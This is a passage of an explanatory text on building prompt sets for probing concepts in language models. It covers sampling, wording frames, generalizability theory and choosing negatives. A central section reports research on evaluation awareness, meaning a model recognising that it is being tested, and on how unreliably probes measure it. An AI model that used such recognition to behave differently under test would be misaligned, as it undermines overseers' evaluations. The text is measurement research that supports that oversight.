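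The meanings still need checking, since *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (2023) used the first listed meaning for each of 100 everyday things and warns that it was sometimes the wrong one. Researchers may also lose examples when they fit the dictionary to their method. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' method works only for single-token concepts, which rules out "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player. It probably rules out many narrow categories too, because their names tend to be long or rare.

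Cleaning up a category list can have a similar effect. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) used THINGS, a database of object concepts, and removed small categories, subcategories and anything that belonged to more than one category. That left 18 of 27 categories and 1,112 concepts. The filter makes scoring simple, but it probably removes untypical members more often than typical ones. Rosch and Mervis found that less typical members were more strongly associated with other categories. Typicality had correlations of 0.67 to 0.83 with how clearly one category dominated.

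A builder can also draw prompts from a large collection of text, which supplies contexts that made-up prompts lack, using a sampling rule that others can repeat. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was exactly 16 tokens long and ended in the name of a day. For comparison, they took excerpts of the same length that ended in another capitalised word.

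A keyword rule finds "Tuesday" but not "the day after tomorrow". It doesn't work for "high-stakes", which has no word to search for, so the builder has to label randomly drawn texts. If one text in two hundred is high-stakes, finding fifty takes about 10,000 labels. A corpus also under-represents things that people know well but seldom write about. Brysbaert and colleagues give "thimble", "nectarine" and "wineglass" as examples of familiar words with low counts.

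A monitor's own logs of user traffic are the natural source for its prompt set, but they contain only what users have sent so far, and the messages that matter most may be the rarest. Privacy rules may keep researchers from seeing some conversations, and the mix of messages can change when the product or its users do. Logs from another company's chatbot have the same problems, and their mix of messages doesn't match the monitor's traffic. People also ask chatbots about a limited range of things, so user traffic may leave out much of a broad concept like "concrete".

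A builder can combine these sources, for example by drawing words from the rated list, using WordNet to separate their meanings and taking sentences from a corpus. The examples with and without the concept should then come from the same mix of sources, or the probe can learn to recognise the source instead of the concept.

### Drawing eighty words for "concrete"

A builder who wants eighty nouns ranging from abstract to concrete can start with the file that Brysbaert and colleagues published. For each word, it gives the mean concreteness rating, the standard deviation (a measure of how much the raters disagreed), the share of raters who knew the word, and the word's count in a collection of 51 million words. The file doesn't give parts of speech, so the builder has to get those from another source, such as WordNet.

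The builder divides the scale into four bands and takes twenty words from each. Survey researchers call such groups strata and this method stratified sampling. It guarantees that every band is represented, which a simple random draw of eighty words does not.

The builder next matches the bands on properties that should not differ between them. Topic is the most important, because the abstract words in the Gemma study were all about public issues. The builder chooses five topics that have words at every level, perhaps religion, law, medicine, money and school. Religion includes "religion" (1.71), "myth" (2.17), "devil" (3.41) and, near the top of the scale, words like "altar". The file does not give topics, so two people should assign them separately and compare their choices.

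Frequency and length are easier. A word could count as common if it occurs at least five times per million words (a count of 255 in the file) and as short if it has six letters or fewer. Four bands, five topics, two levels of frequency and two of length make 4 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations, with one word for each.

Splitting every combination again by number of tokens would make 160 combinations, more than there are words. Instead, the builder can give each band the same number of words that the model splits into multiple tokens. The builder has to check this for each model, with each word inside its sentence, because a space before a word often changes how the model splits it.

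| Mean rating | Common, short | Common, long | Rare, short | Rare, long | Total | Split into several tokens | Nouns from this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 8 | equality (1.41), gloom (1.86) |
| 2 to under 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 8 | outsider (2.33), ally (2.61) |
| 3 to under 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 8 | atom (3.34), facility (3.58) |
| 4 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 8 | concert (4.35), lighter (4.53) |

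Each 5 stands for one word from each topic. The 8 is just an example, and any number works if it is the same in every band.

To fill the grid, the builder shuffles the whole list with a random number generator, records the seed so that others can repeat the shuffle, and goes down the list putting each word in its place if that place is still empty. If one band ends up with too many split words, the builder takes replacements from the same combination further down the list. Some combinations, such as short, rare, abstract words about medicine, may have no words. It is better to fill such a gap from another topic and report the substitution than to make up an example, which would again rely on the builder's memory.

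The two middle bands need extra work. A mean of 3 could come from raters who all chose 3 (a standard deviation of 0) or who split evenly between 1 and 5 (a standard deviation of about 2). Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, plotted the 14,592 nouns in the list and found only a handful with a mean near 3 and a standard deviation even slightly below 1. *Concreteness ratings for 36,000 Estonian words* also reports the most disagreement in the middle of the scale, so the pattern isn't limited to English.

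Pollock advises researchers to choose words with the lowest possible standard deviations. A limit of 1 is reasonable for the two outer bands, although it removes more words at the abstract end. It would remove nearly all the words in the middle.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from words with several meanings. Pollock's example is "deed", which can be a legal document or a heroic act, and Bolognesi mentions "field", as in a field of flowers or a field of research. According to Bolognesi, raters become much more consistent when a sentence makes the meaning clear. Bolognesi also reports that they put literal uses near the concrete end and metaphorical ones near the abstract end.

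The builder should put each word from the middle of the scale into a sentence for each of its main meanings and have people rate it there. "Field" then becomes two items, one at each end of the scale. "Atom" may stay in the middle, because it names a physical thing that nobody can see or touch on its own. Because many words will move, the builder should draw perhaps twice as many middle words as the grid needs. The new ratings and their standard deviations then replace the old ones as labels.

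### Natural proportions or equal cells

The grid has twenty words in every band, which matches the proportions of neither a dictionary nor ordinary text. A dictionary lists each word once, but in ordinary text a word that occurs a hundred times per million is a hundred times as likely to come up as one that occurs once per million. The sample needs the dictionary's proportions to support a claim about English vocabulary, or those of ordinary text to support a claim about the text a model receives in use.

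Sampling in natural proportions is best when the goal is to estimate one overall figure for a known population, such as the share of messages a monitor wrongly flags. It is also safer when nobody knows which properties matter, because a large random sample roughly matches the population even on properties the builder never considered.

Oversampling is better when each cell needs enough examples to train or test the probe. In a proportional draw of eighty words, a band that makes up 5% of the population contributes only four words. If the probe gets 80% of such words right, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 20 percentage points with four words and 9 with twenty.

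This makes the overall figure less precise. Suppose the four bands make up 50%, 5%, 5% and 40% of the population, and the probe is about equally accurate in each. After weighting the results back to those shares, the eighty words are worth only

1 / [(0.50² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.40²) / 20] ≈ 48

words drawn in proportion, so the equal grid gives up about 40% of the sample's value for the overall figure. A builder who has access to traffic logs can avoid the trade-off by training the probe on equal cells and keeping a separate random draw from the logs to estimate how it will do in use.

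## Varying the wording around each example

If each of the eighty nouns in the grid appears in its own sentence, nobody can tell later whether an odd result came from "equality" or from the sentence around it. A crossed design avoids this by putting every noun in every frame, meaning a sentence with a slot for the noun. Ten frames make 800 prompts, which take very little compute to run, and the builder can then average the results for each noun over the frames and for each frame over the nouns.

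The second round of the Gemma study was partly crossed, since all twenty words appeared in the same four plain frames, but it measured only how many features overlapped. The best evidence on how frames affect directions and the scores researchers calculate from them comes from a larger crossed experiment by Noël on a concept that matters for AI safety.

### Thirty-six pairs of frames

The concept is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for it by computing a direction, the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. They then score the direction on other texts and compare the scores of different models. Two earlier studies did this, each with a single wording, and disagreed. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that larger models scored higher, while Manek (2026) found the opposite.

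Noël wrote six evaluation frames and six deployment frames. One evaluation frame places the model in a supervised trial, with human overseers reading the transcript. Others involve a benchmark, a leaderboard or a red team (people who try to make a model misbehave). The deployment frames include a private chat, a request from an app and a job that the model is halfway through. Each of the 36 possible pairs of an evaluation frame and a deployment frame gives one direction per model. The task text inside the frames was identical down to the byte, so only the frames could make the directions differ.

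The frames matter more here than they would around the nouns, because they express the concept. The task text is the same whether or not the prompt is described as a test.

Noël scored every direction on 400 separate texts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect separation. The main results use four of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the scores for three of the 36 pairs. All three use the supervised trial as their evaluation frame.

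| Deployment frame | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Evaluation awareness appears to grow with model size when the frame is about a job, but to shrink when the frame is about a private chat. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

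With only four models, a correlation can easily be noise. Each of the six evaluation frames gave positive correlations with some partners and negative correlations with others, but Noël points out that noise would usually produce this pattern too. If every sign were a coin toss, all six partners of a given evaluation frame would give the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. All six evaluation frames would then show both signs with probability 0.969⁶, or about 83%.

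A better test is whether a pair of frames gives the same trend on different texts. Noël repeatedly split the 400 scoring texts in half and calculated the slope of score against size on each half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776 across the 36 pairs. Half the texts give a less reliable slope than all of them, and the standard correction for this, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives

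2 × 0.776 / (1 + 0.776) = 0.874

for the full set. So the trend really does depend on the frames, at least for these four models. A fifth model could still change it.

The obvious objection is that Noël wrote unusually varied frames and then measured their variety. Noël replies that both published correlations lie within the range that the 36 pairs produced, but this is a weak defence because that range covers 96% of the values a correlation can take. The frames Noël prints in full are more reassuring, because they look like ones a researcher might well write.

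Still, a leaderboard and a red team differ in situation as well as wording, and some of the variation may come from the situation. Someone studying only red-teaming could reasonably leave out the leaderboard frame, but both belong in the set if the claim is about evaluation in general.

### Same frames, same direction

To compare the directions themselves, Noël used ten models from four families. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions,

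cos θ = (d₁·d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

where |d| is the length of d. It is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of frames, but from different halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs of frames had a cosine of 0.3749, which is an angle of about 68 degrees. Whether such an angle means that the directions stand for different concepts is a separate question, but they clearly depended far more on the frames than on the items.

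The cosine of 0.9995 shouldn't reassure researchers, because it comes partly from the design. Each task text appears in both frames, so most of its contribution cancels in the subtraction. Even the direction from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. In the prompts that Manek released, the wording varies from item to item, and a single item reached only 0.138. The nouns need many items as well as many frames, since they carry the concept, do not cancel, and would probably behave more like Manek's prompts.

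If a study examines only one model, it can average the directions from several frames. Suppose every direction has the same length and every two of them have a cosine of c. The average of k directions then has a cosine of

√(kc / (1 + (k − 1)c))

with the average over an unlimited number of frames. With c = 0.375, that is 0.61 for one frame, 0.84 for four and 0.92 for nine. Real directions are less regular than this, and pairs that share a frame count for less than pairs that don't, but even a few frames help a lot.

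### Why more items cannot repair a single frame

Comparing models with a single frame is a version of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy that Clark described in 1973, with one frame in place of one list of words. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated the statistical tests involved and found that, in extreme cases, the tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

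Collecting more data of the wrong sort makes this worse. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments that compare two categories of stimuli, such as nouns and verbs. The standard analysis ignores differences between stimuli within a category. When those differences were moderate, accounting for them reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants only makes a researcher more certain about the particular stimuli tested, and adding items in a single frame likewise only makes a researcher more certain about that frame.

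The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory, a way to measure such errors separately. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, note that most researchers date the theory to a 1972 book, although the work behind it was mainly from the 1960s. An early paper, *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965), gives the example of a particular nurse weighing a person at eleven in the morning on a particular machine. The investigator wants the result to hold for other times, nurses and machines. Time, nurse and machine are each called a facet of the measurement. The person's average over all acceptable combinations of these facets is the universe score, which nobody can observe directly.

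Noël treats models as the things to be measured, and frames and items as facets. A model's score with one frame and one block of items is then a sum:

score = overall mean + model + frame + items + (model × frame) + (model × items) + (frame × items) + residual

The terms in brackets are interactions. Suppose model A has an AUROC of 0.6 in one frame and 0.8 in another, and model B has 0.7 and 0.9. The second frame is easier, but B is ahead by 0.1 in both, so there is no interaction between model and frame. If B instead has 0.8 and 0.6, each model is ahead in one frame and both average 0.7, so the differences between them are entirely due to the interaction.

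If we average each model's scores over the same k frames and n blocks of items, the frame, item and frame × item terms add the same amount to every model's average, so only the other terms affect comparisons. Averaging k independent quantities with equal variance divides that variance by k, so the model × frame variance shrinks to σ²ₘf/k. Likewise, the model × item variance shrinks to σ²ₘᵢ/n. The residual is different for every combination of frame and item block, so its variance shrinks to σ²ᵣ/(kn).

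The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from real differences between models:

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn)

It is 1 if the averages rank the models perfectly and 0 if the ranking reflects only error. Suppose the variances are 1 for models, 9 for model × frame, 1 for model × items and 4 for the residual.

| Frames (k) | Item blocks (n) | Error variance | Coefficient |
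|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 100 | 9 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 9.05 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.45 + 1 + 0.20 = 1.65 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.51 | 0.66 |

One frame with 100 blocks requires as many prompts as twenty frames with five blocks, but the coefficient is 0.10 for the first design and 0.59 for the second. With one frame, the 9 stays in the denominator however many items the researcher adds, so the coefficient can't exceed 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. With a single block of items, it can't exceed 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, however many frames the researcher adds.

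Noël's real variances were more lopsided than these invented ones. The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and the model × frame variance was 13.4 times the model × item variance. With one pair of frames and one block of items, the coefficient was 0.018, which is higher than 0.8% because it leaves out the terms that are the same for every model. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021. The models' ranking also depended on the frames. The smallest model ranked first with 11 of the 36 pairs of frames, and the largest with 14.

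Noël repeated the experiment with Qwen3 and with OLMo-2, a family from a different developer.

| Models | Sizes | Correlation of score with size | Pairs with a positive correlation | Variance due to the model | Coefficient for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

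The coefficient for Qwen2.5 is 0.012 here because Noël recalculated it to make the three families comparable. The problem appears in all three but is much milder in OLMo-2, where larger models score higher with five in every six pairs of frames. A researcher with one pair of OLMo-2 frames would usually get the majority result but wouldn't know how likely that was.

All these coefficients apply to ranking models. A claim about a model's absolute score, such as "this model scores 0.19", needs a stricter coefficient, because a frame that raises every model's score equally changes the scores but not the ranking. In an example from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992), students write three essays, each marked by two raters. Real differences between students have a variance of 0.25, and the errors that affect their ranking have a variance of 0.09, so the coefficient for ranking is 0.25/0.34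 = 0.74. Differences in question difficulty and rater strictness add another 0.03 to the error variance for a student's absolute score, which lowers the coefficient to 0.25/0.37 = 0.68.

### Where the figure of nine frames comes from

Noël estimates that comparing models takes about nine frames, a number found by setting the coefficient to 0.80, a conventional standard for reliability, and solving for k. The answer depends on how much the models really differ, and Noël used a generous figure. The published scores of the four Qwen2.5 models span a range of 0.102, but in Noël's own data, averaged over the frames, the range is only 0.023. Nine frames are enough if the real differences are as large as the published ones, which would mean roughly twenty times as much variance between models as the smaller range implies.

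But the published spread comes from a single wording, so by Noël's own argument much of it is probably interaction. With the differences Noël measured and the same number of item blocks, the coefficient levels off at 0.541 no matter how many frames are added. A separate calculation, which lets the two sides of the contrast vary by different amounts, gives a requirement of 56 evaluation frames. The OLMo-2 models differ more from each other, and their measured variances give a requirement of ten. So nine frames looks more like a minimum than a safe target.

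Mixing four openings with five endings produces twenty frames, but they share parts, so fewer than twenty are independent. Similarly, Noël's 36 pairs contain only six evaluation frames and six deployment frames. Treating the pairs as 36 independent frames gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the whole experiment, but the correct analysis gives 0.257.

Frames do not always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies the same theory to the outputs of language models under three prompting strategies, such as asking the model to reason step by step. The choice of strategy, including its interaction with the model, accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources. The study covers outputs rather than activations and only three strategies, but its result is a good reason to run a pilot before using fifty frames. In the pilot, researchers cross a few frames with a few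 blocks of items, estimate the variances with standard statistical software and put them into the formula.

Estimates from a small pilot are rough. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated data in which three language models mark students' written requests using four wordings of the instructions. The estimated variance was 0.053 between wordings (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.996) and 0.077 between models (0.020 to 4.136). Noël's main results come from four models, so the figures of 0.018 and nine are uncertain in the same way. The general pattern is better supported because it recurred in two more families.

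### What the scoring texts were measuring

Noël's crossed design controlled the prompts used to produce the directions, but not the 400 texts used to score them, which came from an existing dataset. The "testing" texts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" texts are real user requests, so the two classes differ in much more than whether someone is testing the model.

To see how much this matters, Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on texts it wasn't trained on, using clues such as "choice" for testing and "write" for deployment. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.515, and length alone gave 0.595. A direction that responds to multiple-choice questions could therefore score well even if it had nothing to do with evaluation. A check like this is worth running on any scoring set.

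Noël also measured how well a direction scores when it contains no information about evaluation. Manek's direction came from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letters swapped. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, the direction is the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ. Noël multiplied each difference by +1 or −1 at random:

d = (1/204) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with sᵢ = +1 or −1

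This keeps the prompts and the method but removes the meaning. Across four models and two prompt formats, the resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, the published score of 0.190 was below the random average in both formats (0.220 and 0.203).

Random directions do so well partly because of the scoring rule, which takes the best of many layers and counts an AUROC of 0.3 as highly as one of 0.7. Chance alone therefore always produces a score above zero. The two classes of text also differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction tends to separate them a little.

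Noël doesn't conclude that the published directions are meaningless. Depending on the format, one or two of the four models scored clearly above the random level. The trend Chaudhary and colleagues found across fifteen models also fell only from +0.600 to +0.561 after a correction for picking the best layer, although Noël could not run the random-direction test on it.

The scoring texts also limit Noël's own conclusions. Some frames may produce directions that happen to respond to multiple-choice questions, and may do so more in some models than in others. The analysis would count this as model × frame variance. With better-matched scoring texts, the frames might agree more, and the model's share might rise above 0.8%. The cosines avoid this problem because they don't use the scoring texts. Neither result settles whether models represent being tested. Noël presents the study as a claim about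 the measurement and leaves that question to other experiments.

Specifying the frames and texts still leaves some choices open. Noël ran twelve versions of the analysis that all fitted the published description, varying details such as whether to truncate long prompts. These choices contributed 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. At one point in the project, the invisible characters that mark line endings changed the sign of a main result. A study should therefore publish its code and exact prompt files, and report the score for each frame as well as the average.

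### Writing frames that keep the concept fixed

Frames should vary everything except the concept, which is hard to do. Kishore warns that a rewording that changes what the prompt measures makes the error look too large, while near-identical rewordings hide it. "Tell me about limestone" and "Please tell me about limestone" are nearly the same frame. One of the Gemma study's frames, "The concept of limestone", changes too much, because limestone is concrete but a concept is abstract. Using this frame in a study of concreteness arguably changes the example's label from concrete to abstract.

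Kishore recommends writing the definition first, then six to ten wordings that differ only in ways unrelated to it, and asking two experts to confirm that the wordings are equivalent. For the nouns, the frames could differ in length, in tone, in whether they ask or state something, and in where the noun appears. Two suitable frames are "Limestone came up in conversation yesterday" and "Could you help me with my essay on limestone?", which also work with "equality" and "concert". A frame such as "She put the limestone on the table" is unsuitable because half the nouns don't fit it.

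Frames that suit every noun tend to be bland, and people seldom write sentences that would make equal sense about limestone and equality. Corpus sentences are more natural, but each is written for its own noun, so they can't be crossed with the full set of nouns. A builder can use crossed frames to find out how much the wording matters and corpus sentences to check that the result holds in ordinary text.

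Averaging over frames does not remove an error that all of them share. In Kishore's simulation, the models gave longer answers higher marks than human raters did, by 0.23 points on a five-point range for every 9.5 extra words. They did so with every wording, so the generalizability coefficient counted this bias as real differences between the answers. Similarly, if all the concrete nouns in a set are shorter than the abstract ones, a consistent result across ten frames could still reflect word length rather than concreteness.

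There is less agreement on whether to vary the answer format. Kishore includes it among the things to vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) would keep it fixed, along with the task and the content inserted into the prompt, so that every wording measures the same thing. The choice depends on what the study claims. A study of how a model handles multiple-choice questions can use only that format, but a study of a concept in general should include others, because changing the format can alter a direction more than changing the wording does.

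### Other formats and other languages

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested seven concepts, each in three prompt formats. The concepts were relations between words, such as antonym, cause and effect, and singular and plural. In the open-ended English format, the prompt gave five examples, such as "goofy" followed by "serious", and then a new word for the model to answer. Another format did the same in French or Spanish, and the third gave the model four options to choose from. Each of the 21 combinations had fifty prompts, for a total of 1,050. The researchers ran them on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

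The researchers took their vectors from attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few heads that do most to make the model perform the task. To find these heads, the researchers corrupted the examples in a prompt, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold", and then inserted outputs from intact prompts, one head at a time. They kept the heads that most raised the probability of the right answer.

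Function vectors, which earlier work had often treated as representations of the concept itself, depended much more on the prompt's format than on the concept. Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same concept gave vectors that were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, prompts in the same type of format gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

Opiełka and colleagues then compared each head's outputs for all pairs of prompts and selected the heads that best gave similar outputs for prompts with the same concept, whatever their format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept but kept some trace of the format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 within a type of format. The two selection methods picked almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers.

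A steering test shows the effect of the format. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with English words and their French translations, ending with "salty". Without steering, the model gave the beginning of the French translation a 49% probability and "sweet" only 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format to the model's activations. The table gives the token whose probability rose most and the rise in percentage points.

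| Format that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards a French antonym, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly pushed it towards the opening bracket of an answer such as "(d)". A researcher who had only multiple-choice prompts could easily have labelled that vector "antonym".

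Concept vectors usually changed the model's answers less than function vectors did when the formats matched, and they had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained the concept. The researchers also chose the heads for being stable across formats, so some of their stability comes from that choice. A format not used in the selection would be a harder test. But the selection was possible only because every concept appeared in every format. Otherwise, a head that tracked only the format could have been mistaken for one that tracked the concept.

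## Writing counterexamples and checking for surface cues

A prompt set with plenty of items and frames can still measure the wrong thing if its negatives, the texts without the concept, are poorly chosen. A probe learns whatever separates the negatives from the positives. If every positive in a set for envy is a story and every negative is a recipe, a probe that only distinguishes stories from recipes will get a perfect score.

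### Four sorts of negative

Abdelwahab and colleagues define envy as resentment or discontent at an advantage that someone else has and the envious person lacks and wants. The table compares an invented envious sentence with four kinds of negative example. A 1 means the sentence has the property in that column.

| Sort | Example | Person | Feeling | Unpleasant feeling | Feeling about another's advantage |
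|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | Ana watched her sister park the new car and felt bitter that it wasn't hers. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated | Grease the tin and heat the oven to 180 degrees. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept-absent | Ana watched her sister park the new car and reminded her about the permit. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite pole | Ana watched her sister park the new car and felt glad that she had it. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
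| Near miss | Ana watched her sister park the new car and felt bitter that she was late. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose these four numbers are a sentence's activation. For a set with one text on each side, the difference of means is the envious sentence's numbers minus the negative's numbers.

With the unrelated negative, the difference is (1, 1, 1, 1), so any mention of a person raises the score. The concept-absent negative gives (0, 1, 1, 1), and a sentence about grief would score 2 out of 3. The opposite pole gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which responds only to bad moods. The near miss gives (0, 0, 0, 1), so a sentence in which Ana is glad for her sister scores as high as one in which she envies her.

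A near miss is the hardest negative to tell from the concept, but it lacks only one part of the definition, so the set also needs negatives that lack each of the other parts. Here the opposite pole lacks the unpleasantness and the near miss lacks the advantage. Using both as negatives gives a difference of (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The envy sentence then scores 1, these two negatives score 0.5, and the other two score 0, so a cut-off of 0.75, halfway between the means, classifies all five sentences correctly.

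Adding the easy negatives makes the direction worse. With all four in the set, the difference of means is (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75) and the cut-off is about 1.53. The opposite pole and the near miss both score 1.5, so they are only just classified correctly. With a second recipe among the negatives, they both score 1.8 against a cut-off of 1.7 and are misclassified as envy. The linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes still gets them right, because it puts no weight on the first two properties. Real activations are much messier, but a builder should probably compute the direction mostly from hard negatives. Unrelated text still belongs in the test set, since a monitor will process a great deal of it.

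Using opposites as counterexamples has another problem, because "not envious" covers far more than "generous". If the model puts glad and bitter at opposite ends of one scale, neutral text falls in the middle, near the cut-off, where small incidental differences in wording decide its label. The table doesn't show this risk because it scores neutral text 0 for unpleasantness, the same as the glad sentence.

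For steering, opposite poles make more sense, because the aim is to push the model from one to the other. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a matching answer to each question with an opposite one, such as an answer showing autonomy and one showing dependency, with as few changed words as possible. The questions were also rewritten to avoid hinting at the concept. On Gemma-2-9B, adding the difference of means raised the average score for the broadest personality concepts from 0.45 to 3.16 out of 4. That is good evidence that the direction moves answers along the scale, but it doesn't show whether the direction could be used to identify an answer that is neither autonomous nor dependent.

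*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) used near misses to steer between closely related words. Its prompts are lists of clues to a word. The lists for "guilt" and "shame" share clues such as "wrongdoing" and "regret" but differ in others, such as "confess" for guilt and "blush" for shame. Most of what the two words have in common should therefore cancel in the subtraction. If the negatives had been about airports, the direction would mostly have captured unpleasant feelings.

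### Building pairs from old books

Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to build sets in which the two classes differ only in the concept. They settled each definition in two or three rounds. In each round, they had GPT-4o write labelled examples without seeing the draft definition, relabelled the examples separately themselves, and added to the draft any feature they had relied on when labelling but had left out.

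Next they collected templates by splitting English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into sentences and taking one to three consecutive sentences at a time. They then used GPT-4o to discard passages that were garbled or not mainly about people, which left 30,000.

For each template, GPT-4o received one prompt for a text with the concept and another for a text without it. Both texts had to copy the template's order of subjects and verbs but not its meaning, and the setting in the prompts changed every five examples. The negative prompt also ruled out the opposite of the concept, so most of the negative texts lack the concept rather than express its opposite. A few are closer to near misses. In one envy pair, the narrator of the positive text scrolls through a woman's flawless selfies and suppresses a sigh, while the narrator of the negative text admires her picture and leaves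 a kind comment.

GPT-4o does not always follow such instructions, so the researchers had it relabel every text using the definition. They revised the labelling prompt until GPT-4o was right on more than 90% of at least 360 hand-labelled examples. They kept only pairs in which it labelled one text "present" and the other "absent". They also removed any pair in which either text named the concept, for example with a word beginning "ambit" or "aspir".

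| Concept | Texts in the final set | Hand-labelled texts | Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | Accuracy of the probe at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360 | 98% | 91% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 92% | 90% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 92% | 96% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 471 | 93% | 95% |

The labelling accuracies for ambition and envy come from an easier test than those for investigation and democracy. Four people labelled the ambition and envy examples, and the researchers left out borderline or disputed ones (37 of 397 for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy). One person labelled all the examples for investigation and democracy.

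Keeping only pairs whose texts get opposite labels makes the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose GPT-4o labels 92% of texts correctly, its mistakes are independent, and every pair has one positive and one negative. It then labels both texts correctly in 0.92² = 84.6% of pairs and both incorrectly in 0.08² = 0.6%. The filter keeps both groups and drops the other pairs, so about 99% of the remaining pairs have correct labels. The filter works less well when GPT-4o has written two negatives by mistake, because a single labelling error then gives the pair opposite labels and the filter keeps it.

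### Did the words give the answer away?

In this study, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained a probe on the average of a text's layer-0 activations, the fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. The probe identified ambition with 87% accuracy, which suggests that the texts still differ in more than the concept, or at least that the concept is easy to spot from vocabulary.

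Such a probe can use only the choice of words. If e₁ to e_T are the layer-0 activations of a text's T tokens, its score is

w·(e₁ + ... + e_T)/T + b = (w·e₁ + ... + w·e_T)/T + b

Each token adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of its position, so shuffling the tokens would not change the score. The probe on the last token at layer 15, halfway through the model, was only four percentage points better.

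The researchers think averaging is a crude way of taking context into account, but is enough for texts of a few sentences. To test longer texts, they had a model write fifty stories for each concept. Each story has three paragraphs of ten sentences that do not express the concept, linked by two sentences that do. The score from the last token rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell again afterwards. The score from the average of all tokens so far did not follow the concept. They conclude that the model does more than register which words are present.

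It surely does, but the stories are weak evidence for that. By the end of the first linking sentence, the running average covers eleven sentences, ten of them unrelated, so even an obvious cue word would be hard to detect. A fairer comparison would average the layer-0 activations over the current sentence alone. If that average also rose in the linking sentences, vocabulary could explain the pattern.

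A probe could classify the ambition pairs that the researchers print correctly by telling work from leisure. From a template about baking brown bread, GPT-4o produced a pair in which one woman works day and night on innovative apps and another spends an evening sorting family albums. Other pairs match a startup founder with an elderly visitor to a gallery, and a person nearing 100,000 followers with someone looking at old photos. The researchers acknowledge that subtle patterns may still reveal the label.

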